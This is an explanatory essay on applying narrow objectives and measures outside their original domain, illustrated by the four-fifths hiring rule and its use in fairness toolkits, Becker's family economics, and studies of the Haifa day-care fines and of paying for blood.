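# Applying a narrow objective outside its domain: cases, causes and arguments

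## What it means to apply an objective outside its domain

People often design a formula, measure or computer model for one kind of decision and then use it for another. Economists have used market reasoning to study families, health systems have used spending forecasts to find patients who need care, and police forces have used a model of earthquake aftershocks to plan patrols. Many such uses work well. Others fail, and the failure can be hard to notice because the formula still returns a number that looks like an answer. The result depends largely on whether success means the same thing in the new setting as it did in the old one.

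### The four-fifths rule

A simple rule from American employment law shows the whole process. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, and three other federal agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers may select staff. Under these guidelines (EEOC, 1978), the agencies compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A rate below four-fifths of the highest generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection process works to a group's disadvantage.

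Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, and their ratio is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. That is below 0.80, so the rule indicates adverse impact. If the employer had hired 48 women, the ratio would be exactly 0.80 and the rule would not indicate adverse impact.

The agencies offered the four-fifths rule as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not as a test of guilt. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines calls it a "rule of thumb". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to California in 1972, where by one later account the drafters chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. The state's enforcement staff could not run statistical tests on every employer. By 1978 the EEOC itself faced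 an estimated 80,000 investigations a year at the high end and needed a quick way to decide where to look.

The agencies also make exceptions to the rule in both directions. If an employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but the numbers are too small to mean much and the agencies would normally take no action. Their opposite example is a ban on applicants with an arrest record. If the ban disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio of 0.94 easily satisfies the rule. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and in a large sample the agencies would treat that as adverse impact.

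After the ratio flags a gap, a court still has to settle questions that the ratio doesn't address. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows claims of "disparate impact", in which a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps of such a claim. In the example, the women who sue must first identify a particular practice, such as a strength test, and show that it caused the gap. The employer can answer that the test is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", which may be true for warehouse work but not for desk work. If that answer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective test that would exclude fewer of them. An employer with a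 ratio of 0.70 may therefore be found liable or not. The comparison group can also be disputed. Watkins and Chen ask whether a court should compare the women in Brooklyn's fire crews with the women of Brooklyn or with those of all New York City.

The rule's standing is now in doubt. The same opinion, dated 9 June 2026, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they provide for liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It interprets "business necessity" as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines. The same publication's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History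 Guidance* (2026) reports that the commission dropped its separate guidance on arrest and conviction records later that month. Neither step removes liability under Title VII itself, and private plaintiffs can still sue. In the example, the employer's chances in court depend a good deal on which reading prevails, although the ratio is 0.70 under either.

### From rule of thumb to fairness metric

Computer scientists who wanted to detect discrimination by algorithms found in the rule something rare in law: a number. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues turned it into a formula, which Watkins and Chen quote in full. A data set "has disparate impact" if

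Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 marks the majority group and X = 0 the minority. Each side of the fraction is simply the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome.

The formula resembles the guidelines' rule but differs from it in four ways. It defines the wrong itself by a ratio that the guidelines treat as evidence that might prompt an investigation. It covers any yes-or-no decision, not just hiring. It compares a group with the majority rather than with the group that has the highest rate, which can reverse the result. If an employer hires 50% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 42% of another, the second minority's ratio under the guidelines is 42/60, or 0.70, which is flagged. Under the formula it is 42/50, or 0.84, which passes. The formula also treats a ratio of exactly 0.80 differently. In one of the agencies' own examples,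 Hispanic applicants succeed at 48% and white applicants at 60%, and the agencies see no adverse impact. Under the formula, the same ratio counts as adverse impact because the threshold is "less than or equal to" 0.80.

Software then spread the number further. Watkins and Chen examined seven toolkits for checking models' fairness in early 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied a band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as the false alarm rate. Another product used the threshold for mortgages, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention it. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, and Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who took one from IBM's toolkit instead.

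Their survey shows how widely the number spread, but not that anyone lost a lawsuit or a loan because of it. A developer who computes the ratio as a rough warning is using it much as the agencies did. The problem arises when the software labels the result "fair" or "pass".

### Objective, proxy, domain and logic

An objective is what people build, train or pay a system to achieve, stated so that they can score success. The agencies' objective was to pick out employers worth investigating. They used the ratio as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. A developer who adjusts a lending model until the ratio reaches 0.80 has a different objective, which now includes the proxy. A domain is a kind of setting and decision with its own population, purpose and standard of success, so hiring and mortgage lending are separate domains. Transfer means using a system, measure or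 rule in a domain other than the one its makers had in mind.

Domains differ in their goals, measures and rules of conduct as well as their data. Sociologists call a connected set of these, typical of one institution, a logic. In the 1991 essay *Bringing Society Back In*, Roger Friedland and Robert Alford argued that each major institution of Western society has a central logic, a set of practices and symbols that organises what people in it do and how they understand it. The market runs on accumulation and price, the state on law and hierarchy, and the family on unconditional loyalty to its members. Friedland and Alford saw many political struggles as disputes over which logic should govern an activity, for instance whether the market or the state should regulate access to housing and health care.

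A measure usually makes sense only alongside the goals and rules that surround it. Employment regulators have few investigators and work within a legal process that includes burdens of proof and defences. A crude ratio does little damage there because later stages can correct it. Software developers adopted the ratio without that process, so an engineer who tunes a model to meet it may have no later stage to correct its errors.

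### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the portability trap. People fall into it when they fail to understand that a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues attribute the trap to good professional habits. Programmers learn to admire code that works anywhere, because others can reuse it. Machine learning strengthens this habit by grouping problems by their form. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will make a bad employee are all "binary classification", so a method that improves one of these predictions appears to improve them all.

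Error rates don't measure how much harm a mistake does. In a first screening of job applications, wrongly letting someone through means an extra interview for the employer, while wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chances. In a criminal court, a false alarm can keep a person in jail. The same error rates may therefore be tolerable in one setting and indefensible in the other.

Selbst and colleagues conclude that making a system fair requires its designer to build in facts about the particular court or firm and assumptions that hold there, which makes the system unsuitable for other settings. The problem arises even within a single domain, since two court districts may have different concerns about fairness. They think technical methods for adapting a model to a new context help only to a degree, because these methods represent a change of context as a change in the statistical pattern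 of the data (a distribution shift). The purpose of a decision can change without any change in the data.

This argument is conceptual and includes no count of failed transfers. It is strongest for goals like fairness, whose meaning depends on the institution. Moving a program that reads handwritten digits from a post office to a bank is less risky, because both need to know which digit the writer meant.

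### Walzer's spheres of justice

The portability trap concerns tools that work badly in their new place. The political philosopher Michael Walzer supplied a reason to object to some crossings even when everything works smoothly. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), as Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, summarise it, Walzer divides social life into spheres, each with its own main good. People attach a shared meaning to that good, and the meaning yields a principle for distributing it. Medical care should go to those who need it. Commodities go to whoever will trade for them, jobs to those who merit them, and political power to citizens who start as equals and persuade one another. (Critics doubt that people share such meanings firmly enough to settle who gets what.)

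Walzer accepts inequality within a sphere. A sick person may rightly get more care than a healthy one, and a successful trader more money than an unsuccessful one. For Walzer, injustice begins when an advantage in one sphere brings advantages in others, as when money buys political office, family connections secure a place at school, or political power gets someone better doctors. He calls a good "dominant" when those who have it can "command a wide range of other goods" simply because they have it. His remedy is to keep the spheres relatively autonomous.

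Stevens and colleagues apply the theory to large technology companies. They propose adding a digital sphere, where the good is digital products and expertise and the principle is a form of merit, so Google and Apple may have earned their position in it fairly. But hospitals, schools and governments now want digital solutions so badly that digital expertise has become a dominant good. It gives the companies influence over medicine and teaching, where they lack professional knowledge and public accountability. Stevens and colleagues call this a sphere transgression. Their clearest case is the contact-tracing software that Google and Apple built during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software protected privacy well, so a critic concerned only with privacy had little to object to, but it still gave the two companies a part in running public health.

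They concede that the digital may be less a sphere than a layer running through all the others, but they defend the idea as a useful way of looking. This is a real weakness, because Walzer's argument needs a boundary for someone to cross. Their essay introduces a set of articles and does not try to measure whether patients or pupils ended up worse off. It does give grounds for asking who is entitled to decide, which accuracy figures do not address. The theory also has to be stretched to cover measures, since Walzer wrote about people who convert one advantage into another, and a formula has no advantages. But his claim that an activity can have its own standard, which a standard from elsewhere may displace, does extend to formulas.

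### Three kinds of transfer

The word "transfer" covers three different situations, and evidence that would settle a doubt about one of them may be useless for another.

Sometimes people use the same measure for the same purpose on a new population. For example, an employer takes a test that predicts good work at one factory and gives it to applicants at another. The purpose is still to find good workers, so whether the test suits the second factory is a factual question, which the employer can answer by checking whether high scorers there work well.

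People may instead use an old score to answer a new question. The four-fifths ratio was used to decide which employers to look at, and the toolkits used it to decide whether a model is fair. Proof that the ratio worked well for the first question doesn't show that it works for the second. Somebody has to find out what the second question requires and check whether the ratio meets those requirements.

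The hardest case is imposing one standard of success on an activity that already has another. Stevens and colleagues mention the certificates that Google gives to schools for "outstanding" use of its classroom software. Displaying a certificate does not change a school's aims. But if a head teacher began to run the school so as to keep the certificate, skill with a product would replace education as the goal. Testing how accurately Google awards its certificates could not show whether that was a good exchange, so people would have to argue about what a school is for. The kinds of case can also overlap. For example, a lender that adopts the hiring ratio applies it to new customers and to a new question at once.

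None of this makes it suspect in itself to use a method outside its original domain. In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described an experiment on whether a woman could taste if the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Courts now use the test named after him, Fisher's exact test, to compare hiring rates. Applied to the 60 men and 42 women, it shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large fewer than two times in a hundred. The test works in both settings because it is used only to check whether chance could explain the difference. Finding the reasons for the difference takes other evidence.

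The hiring guidelines let the agencies consider how a procedure performed elsewhere when an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, provided that the other employer used it "in the same manner in similar circumstances". That condition is a fair guide to other transfers, including those in family economics and language models. Each case requires establishing what carried over and what did not.

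## Market economics applied to the family

In the 1960s the American economist Gary Becker began to study families with methods economists had developed for firms and markets. Family members rarely charge one another for anything, so he carried over the economists' way of reasoning rather than prices and profits themselves. In *A Treatise on the Family* (1981) he assumed that people maximise their utility (how well a situation matches their preferences), that those preferences are stable, and that "implicit or explicit markets" coordinate what different people do. Robert Pollak, in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* (2002), credits Becker with putting the family on the profession's research agenda. Pollak has spent much of his career criticising Becker, but mostly with Becker's own methods, and their dispute is largely about which assumptions fit family life.

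### The household as a small factory

Economists before Becker usually had firms produce things and households consume them. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, argued that households produce as well, and borrowed the description "small factory" for them. A household buys goods and combines them with its members' time to make what they actually want, such as a meal, a night's sleep or an evening at the theatre. He called these products commodities and gave each one a production function:

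Zᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ, Tᵢ)

Here Zᵢ is the amount of commodity i, xᵢ the goods that go into it, Tᵢ the time, and fᵢ the recipe that turns goods and time into the product. People can turn time into money by working longer, so a household faces a single limit on everything it does. At a constant hourly wage w, the limit is

Σ pᵢxᵢ + Σ wTᵢ = V + wT

where pᵢ stands for prices, V for income other than wages and T for all the hours available. Becker called the right-hand side full income. It is the money the household would have if it spent every hour earning.

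Suppose a home-cooked dinner takes £5 of ingredients and an hour's work, while a bought one costs £12 and takes 15 minutes to fetch. For someone who earns £6 an hour, the full cost, including time valued at that wage, is £11 for the home-cooked dinner and £13.50 for the bought one. For someone who earns £20 an hour, the home-cooked dinner costs £25 and the bought one £17. Higher wages should therefore push people towards buying dinner. Becker used the same reasoning to explain why Americans had a reputation for saving time and wasting goods, and why they cooked steaks and chops rather than slow stews.

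Applying market economics to household time worked well, because time is scarce at home just as it is in a factory. But the calculation counts an hour of cooking only as a cost. Pollak points out that people who like cooking and dislike cleaning get something from the hour itself as well as from the dinner. The cost of a dinner then depends partly on their tastes, so an economist can't work it out from wages and prices alone.

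Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure most of Becker's commodities, which included children, health, prestige and "pleasures of the senses". In *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, Bergstrom (1995) reports that Pollak and his colleague Michael Wachter advised economists to replace "child quality" with something narrower, such as test scores or the number of dental cavities. These proxies can be counted, but few parents would accept them as a full account of what they want for a child.

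### Dividing the work

Becker's 1965 paper has one short passage on families with several members. In it, he argued that members who are relatively better at earning will spend less time on work at home and the others will spend more.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 40 hours a week to divide between paid work and housework. In an hour Ana can earn £32 or finish 4 household tasks, and Ben can earn £12 or finish 3. Ana is better at both, but each task costs her £8 in lost pay and costs Ben only £4, so Ben has a comparative advantage in housework.

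| | Ana's paid hours | Ben's paid hours | Household tasks | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both split the week equally | 20 | 20 | 140 | £880 |
| They specialise | 35 | 0 | 140 | £1,120 |

By specialising they get the same housework done and earn £240 more. Only Ana still divides her week between paid work and housework. This fits a theorem from Becker's *Treatise*, quoted by the economics blog Taejunomics (2012), that no more than one member of an efficient household does both kinds of work when comparative advantages differ. Becker held that even two identical spouses would gain from specialising, because each could invest in the skills for one kind of work.

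The table leaves out what happens to Ben afterwards. Ana's wage will probably rise with experience while his stagnates, leaving him with little earning power if they separate. The table also doesn't show who gets to spend the £1,120. Firms settle that question by paying wages, whereas Becker used altruism to explain how families settle it.

### The rotten kid theorem

Becker's altruist is usually the head of the household. In the case of a married couple, Pollak writes the husband's utility as

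Uₕ = W(Yₕ, U_w(Y_w))

where Yₕ is what the husband consumes, Y_w is what his wife consumes, and U_w is her own utility. He gains when she gains, and he accepts her view of what is good for her.

Becker claimed that one altruistic member, if rich enough to make gifts to everybody else, could get a selfish family to cooperate. Under his rotten kid theorem, each person who receives gifts will act to maximise the whole family's income, however little they care about the others. The blog Econlife (2014) quotes his comparison with Adam Smith, in which enough love from one member leads the others "by an 'invisible hand'" to behave as if they loved everyone too.

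In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) sets out the argument as a two-stage game. The children first choose actions that determine the family's income, and the parent then divides it. Suppose a parent earns £900 a week, Tom earns £100 and Jane £200, and the parent wants to keep half of the total and give each child a quarter. The total is £1,200, so the parent gives Tom £200 and Jane £100, leaving each child with £300. Suppose Tom then finds a way to earn £40 more that would cost Jane £100. The family's total would fall to £1,140 and Tom's quarter to £285, so he turns down the opportunity because it would leave him £15 worse off.

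Bergstrom objects that the theorem fails once economists make "slight concessions toward realism", such as adding a second year. Suppose Tom has £100 to spare and could turn it into £150 by saving it until next year. If the parent shares out the family's money next year in the usual proportions, whatever Tom did this year, he will get only a quarter of the £150, or £37.50. He will probably spend the £100 now, although the family would have gained from his saving it. The theorem can also fail when a family faces an all-or-nothing choice, such as moving house or having a child.

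Leisure causes trouble too. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom worked out what the children's preferences must be like for the theorem to hold in general. Each child's utility has to take the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

where xᵢ is the money child i can spend and a is the list of everything the family members do. A(a) is the value of an extra pound, which must be the same for every child, and Bᵢ(a) is the direct effect of those actions on child i. If the children's utilities have this form, the parent can always move utility from one child to another at a rate of one for one, so a child can gain only by enlarging the total. But suppose that Tom enjoys money more when he has plenty of free time. By working too little, he makes a pound do more good in his hands than in Jane's, and the parent may respond by giving him more. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus Rotten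 Kid*, reaches a similar condition in a more general model: selfish members must not be able to alter the altruist's trade-off between their payoffs and her own.

Becker conceded much of this. In the enlarged edition of the *Treatise* he listed the theorem's main assumptions: everything is for sale (which rules out leisure), there is only one period, and the parents choose after the children, without bargaining or threats. Pollak thinks these assumptions are so restrictive that they cast doubt on the theorem's relevance. The number of givers also matters. Bergstrom explains in his survey that when two people love the same child, each benefits from the other's gifts, and if they decide separately how much to give, the outcome may be inefficient.

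### Whether it matters who receives the money

If £100 of the parent's weekly pay went to Tom instead, the parent would cut Tom's gift by £100, and everyone would end up with the same amount as before. What a family buys should therefore depend on its total income and not on who receives it. Economists call this income pooling. The same prediction follows from any model in which the family acts as if it had a single set of preferences, even if no one in it is an altruist. If families pool their income, a government gains nothing by paying child support to mothers rather than fathers.

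A change in British policy offered a better test than comparing families in which wives earn more with families in which they earn less, because such families differ in many other ways. Between 1977 and 1979 the state phased out a tax allowance for children, which usually raised the father's take-home pay, and replaced it with a tax-free payment to the mother. The sum involved was about 6% of an average household's spending. Fisher (2015) describes research on the change in *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption*. Shelly Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing had risen relative to spending on men's. Jennifer Ward-Batts later confirmed the pattern, with estimates that imply a rise of about 22% for women's clothing and a fall of 43% for men's. She also found more spending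 on toys and pocket money and less on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff.

Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the clothing comparison for couples without children. The reform did not affect these couples, yet their spending on women's clothing also rose relative to men's, so something else, such as fashion or prices, might explain the shift among parents. Hotchkiss concluded that the data could not rule out either pooling or bargaining. Ward-Batts studied a wider range of goods and found no similar shifts among childless couples, which restores some of the original case.

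The payment also grew while its recipient changed. Official figures in the UK Parliament's *Child benefits and allowances* show that weekly support for a standard-rate taxpayer with one young child rose from £2.71 in April 1977 to £4.00 in April 1979, both at 1979 prices. A clean test has to separate the effect of a larger payment from the effect of a new recipient.

The question returned to British politics in the late 1990s, when the government planned to pay a new tax credit to a couple's main earner. The Women's Budget Group's *From the purse to the wallet* describes the campaigners' argument that this would take money from women, who were more likely than men to spend it on children. In 2003 the government moved much of the credit to the main carer, and Fisher used the change as a second test. In a sample of 3,757 households, he compared low-income couples, who were likely to be affected,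 with middle-income couples.

Clothing showed no clear effect this time. Clothes had become much cheaper by 2003, so couples may have had less reason to disagree about them. Among low-income couples, spending on toys and musical instruments rose relative to the comparison group, and gambling fell by about a third. Home improvements rose sharply, but from a base of only £1.31 a week. In the poorest households, holiday spending fell. Fisher suggests that a husband who thinks the marriage may end would rather pay for a holiday now than for a kitchen he may not be there to use, but this is a guess about motives. Fisher tested fourteen kinds of spending, so one or two of the changes could be due to chance, although he found no such effects when he tested for imaginary reforms.

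Evidence from poorer countries is mixed but leans the same way. Fisher cites one study that found income pooling in Brazil, and others from Mexico, South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire in which children benefited when women's bargaining position improved. Together, the results make it hard to believe that families in general pool their income, but they don't show that the effect is large everywhere or that the extra money always goes to children.

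### Bargaining without a single household objective

Economists who doubted pooling could keep Becker's maximising individuals and drop the idea of one objective for the whole household. Lundberg and Pollak (1996), in *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage*, review models in which a husband and wife have separate preferences and negotiate. The outcome depends on each spouse's threat point, the utility that he or she could expect if they failed to agree. In the usual version, the couple settle on the division that maximises

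(Uₕ − Tₕ)(U_w − T_w)

where Tₕ and T_w are the threat points. Suppose that utility is just money, and that the husband would have £500 a week alone and the wife £300. Together they have £1,000, because sharing a home saves them £200. The formula splits the saving equally, so he gets £600 and she gets £400. If the state now moves £100 of income from him to her, and she would keep it after a separation, both threat points become £400 and each spouse gets £500. The couple's total has not changed, but the division has. In Becker's model, the altruist would have undone the transfer.

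Lundberg and Pollak have also proposed a model in which each spouse's threat is to stop cooperating while staying married, so a payment to the mother can matter even if neither spouse is thinking of divorce. The mother's gain may fade over time, since couples who marry after the reform can take it into account when they agree on the terms of their marriage.

Collective models, which Pierre-André Chiappori developed, leave the bargaining itself unspecified. They assume only that the outcome is efficient, meaning that neither spouse could do better without the other doing worse. The couple then act as if they were maximising

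μU_w + (1 − μ)Uₕ

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the wife's preferences. If μ is constant, the household behaves as though it had one objective, and pooling holds. If μ rises with the wife's own income, or with a divorce law that favours her, pooling fails. Even efficiency may be too much to assume. Pollak notes that some bargaining models allow spouses to get stuck in arrangements that both would like to change, and that economists need such models if they want to know when families avoid this.

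### Care, power and the limits of prediction

Feminist economists objected to Becker's conclusions and, in some cases, to the whole method. Pollak quotes Barbara Bergmann, who in 1995 called the conclusions "preposterous" and argued that the theory left out crucial considerations. She thought it led almost inevitably to the view that the family is benign and that government intervention would be useless or harmful. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that the assumption of an altruistic head of household does not fit the facts, since men often neglect the interests of their wives and daughters.

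Pollak replies that Nussbaum read too much into the word "altruist". Becker's altruist need not give equal weight to everyone, and a husband who puts nearly all the weight on himself still qualifies. This answers the charge that Becker assumed men to be fair, but not the complaint about power. In the altruist model the head gets the division he likes best among those the family can afford, a result Pollak says the model is "rigged" to produce. A wife whose husband puts nearly all the weight on himself cannot bargain for more.

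The criticism about care is harder to answer by adding a second set of preferences. Becker's equations value an hour with a child at the wage the parent gives up. No one actually pays this amount, unlike the fines that day-care centres in Haifa later charged parents who came late. Still, valuing care this way makes an hour of it look interchangeable with an hour of anything else at the same price. Pollak's point about cooking applies more strongly here, because many parents want time with the child as well as a well-raised child. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that people value some things in different ways, not just in different amounts.

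Frances Woolley, another feminist economist, urged her colleagues to build better models with the same tools instead of "just bashing Becker". Pollak agrees, and regards Becker as an inadvertent ally of feminist economics. Bargaining models support this view to some extent, since they added unequal power to the mathematics. Critics who reject the method altogether need another way to explain spending patterns.

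Economists can also reply that predicting behaviour, such as the lower earner doing most of the housework, is different from recommending it. Becker's 1965 paper supports reading his theory in this modest way. He wrote in a footnote that his prediction about pay and working hours would usually hold even if households were impulsive or bound by habit, so it doesn't depend on people having good reasons for what they do.

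That reply is fair when an economist only forecasts behaviour, but it doesn't help when the forecast is wrong, as it often seems to be with pooling. It also fails when someone uses the model to judge a policy. Pollak observes that an economist can attribute differences in households' behaviour to different tastes or to different skill at producing things, and that the choice makes no difference to prediction. It can, however, reverse a judgment about welfare. Suppose one family spends more hours on child care than another with the same wages, either because its members are slower at the work or because they enjoy it more. The model predicts the same hours under both explanations. But if the government replaced a cash allowance with free nursery places, the family might well gain if its members were slower, and might lose if they enjoyed the work.

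## Fines for late parents at day-care centres in Haifa

Economists who study crime, such as Becker, generally expect a penalty to reduce the behaviour it punishes if nothing else changes. In 1998 Gneezy and Rustichini tested this on parents who arrived late to collect their children from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They reported in *A Fine is a Price* (2000) that lateness roughly doubled after the centres began fining parents. Their result became the standard example of crowding out, the weakening of a moral or social motive by a payment or penalty.

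### Ten centres over twenty weeks

The ten centres were private and in the same part of town, and each took 28 to 37 children aged one to four. They closed at 4 p.m. The parents' contract gave the closing time but mentioned no consequence for missing it. When a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child. Parents rarely came after 4.30.

For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for every pick-up after 4.10 p.m. Parents paid it at the end of the month with their usual fee of 1,400 shekels. The money went to the owner, and the teacher who had waited got nothing extra. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason. The other four centres never had a fine and served as a control group.

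The fine was small compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Babysitters charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid about as much as a babysitter would have charged for that time. The figures below are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from each centre's weekly counts.

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 9–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
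|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Assuming every child came every day, parents at the six centres were late for about 5% of pick-ups before the fine and about 11% from the ninth week of the study on. The average number of late pick-ups per centre rose from 6.5 in the first week of the fine to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 in the next three weeks. Lateness did not fall back in the four weeks that the researchers kept counting after the fine ended.

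### Doubts about the data

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase in lateness, even with a sample of only ten centres. The study began with twelve, but the researchers dropped two whose records were incomplete. Lateness rose in all six fined centres, by between 5 and 13 late pick-ups a week, while no control centre's average rose by as much as one. If the fine had made no difference, a random choice of six centres from the ten would have picked the six with the largest increases about once in 210 tries. The small sample matters more for other questions, such as whether parents in another city, or parents facing a larger fine, would behave the same way.

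Critics have also questioned the records. The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe because, he wrote, people in Israel rarely enforce rules, and he asked how the researchers had collected their data. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes his complaints that nobody had tried to check the research assistants' counts and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gelman (2024), in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia*, published similar doubts from Nick Brown, who investigates errors in published research. Brown thought it odd that the number of children at each centre never changed in twenty weeks, but the published table gives only one figure per centre, which may be the number enrolled. Gelman said he had not looked into the paper in detail, and neither Brown nor Rubinstein showed that the counts were wrong.

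Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment, partly in response to Rubinstein. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) again used ten centres, four of them as controls, and a 10-shekel fine. This time they recorded each family's lateness separately, and the managers agreed to take calls from Rubinstein. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. These results support the original finding, but they come from the same two economists, in a short draft they never published in a journal.

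Readers of Gelman's post pointed to an online survey that gave the opposite result. Respondents imagined themselves as parents at such a centre, and those who faced a fine expected to be late less often. The survey's researchers acknowledged that such predictions are weak evidence of how parents would actually behave. Still, the result means that people do not recognise the effect in themselves.

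### Why a fine might increase lateness

"A Fine Is a Price" argues that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents saw a teacher who waited as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Once lateness cost 10 shekels, parents saw waiting as a service they could buy as often as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but not why the old restraint did not return when the fine ended. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that using three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They also inferred what parents thought from how they behaved. The centres told teachers when hiring them that waiting with late children was part of the job, so any parents who saw it as a favour were partly mistaken.

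Their other main explanation is that the fine lowered the penalty parents expected, which requires no change in their morals. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could only guess whether a manager would do nothing or exclude their child if they were late too often. Suppose that an extra half-hour is worth 20 shekels to a parent, that losing the place would cost 2,000, and that the parent sees a 1% chance of losing it each time. The expected penalty is then 20 shekels, which cancels the gain. A manager who announces a 10-shekel fine gives the impression that this is the worst she will do. If the parent now puts the chance of exclusion at zero, the expected penalty falls to 10 shekels, and being late becomes worthwhile.

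Gneezy and Rustichini model this idea as a game between parents and an owner who may be severe or mild. A parent's gain in each period is (v − f)d, where d is the amount of delay, v is the value of each unit of delay and f is the fine. While parents are unsure of the owner's type, they keep d just low enough that neither type would find it worth acting. Charging a fine reveals that the owner is mild. Since v is greater than f, parents then choose the longest delay they can, and they continue after she drops the fine because they still believe she is mild. The model predicts all three stages of the experiment. It also fits the slow rise in lateness in the first weeks, when parents may have been testing how much the centre would tolerate.

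That climb may have another cause. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second, so each late parent makes lateness seem less of an imposition to the next parent. The fine may have moved the centres from a stable state in which few parents were late to another in which many were. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not use their data to choose between an explanation based on information and one based on norms.

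Gneezy and Rustichini had some indirect support for the explanation based on social norms. In a separate experiment, they paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. They also promised some participants a tenth of a shekel, one shekel or three shekels for each correct answer. Those promised a tenth of a shekel did worse than every other group, including those promised nothing. Participants were not learning how mild a punishment would be, so the mention of a tiny payment probably changed how they saw the task.

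Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the explanation that people treat a fine as a price. They paid people in advance for a tedious task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some faced no penalty for failing, and others had to pay the partner either a small sum or one in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but people who had scored as caring about others' outcomes did less of the work when failing meant paying the partner, and more selfish people did more. When the money went to the experimenter instead, the caring people did more of the work. They apparently saw a payment to the partner as settling the debt and a payment to anyone else as a punishment. This is good evidence that a fine can work as a price, but it doesn't prove that the fine in Haifa did, because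 the teacher who had to wait there received none of the money.

### Paying for blood

The idea of crowding out is older than the Haifa study. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where people gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where many sold it. He argued that payment would reduce the supply, because people who gave out of duty would stop. He also thought it would make the blood more dangerous, because a donor who needs money has a reason to hide an illness such as hepatitis. The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1972 that a market only adds an option, since anyone who wants to give can still do so. They disagreed about whether a gift means the same to the giver when other people are paid for the same thing.

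Some experiments support Titmuss. In a Swedish study from 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked people to take a health examination that would let them become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, but only 30% agreed when offered 50 kronor, about $7. When they could give the money to a children's cancer charity, 53% agreed. The researchers found no significant effect among men.

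Research on actual donations mostly finds the opposite. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012), in *Will There Be Blood?*, studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and also ran a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further. The Red Cross did not have to turn away a larger share of people as ineligible, which counts against Titmuss's second claim, although that share is only a proxy for blood safety. But a substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive that offered no reward, so counting only the donations at rewarded drives would overestimate the gain.

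Lacetera and colleagues also followed nearly 100,000 people in a field experiment. Donations again rose with the value of the reward, then fell briefly after the offer ended, partly because people had changed when they gave. One result in *Rewarding Altruism?* (2011) looks more like crowding out, because people who received a surprise reward were less likely to donate afterwards than people who received none. Those who were rewarded had come to give blood for free, and the reward may have made the act feel less like a gift.

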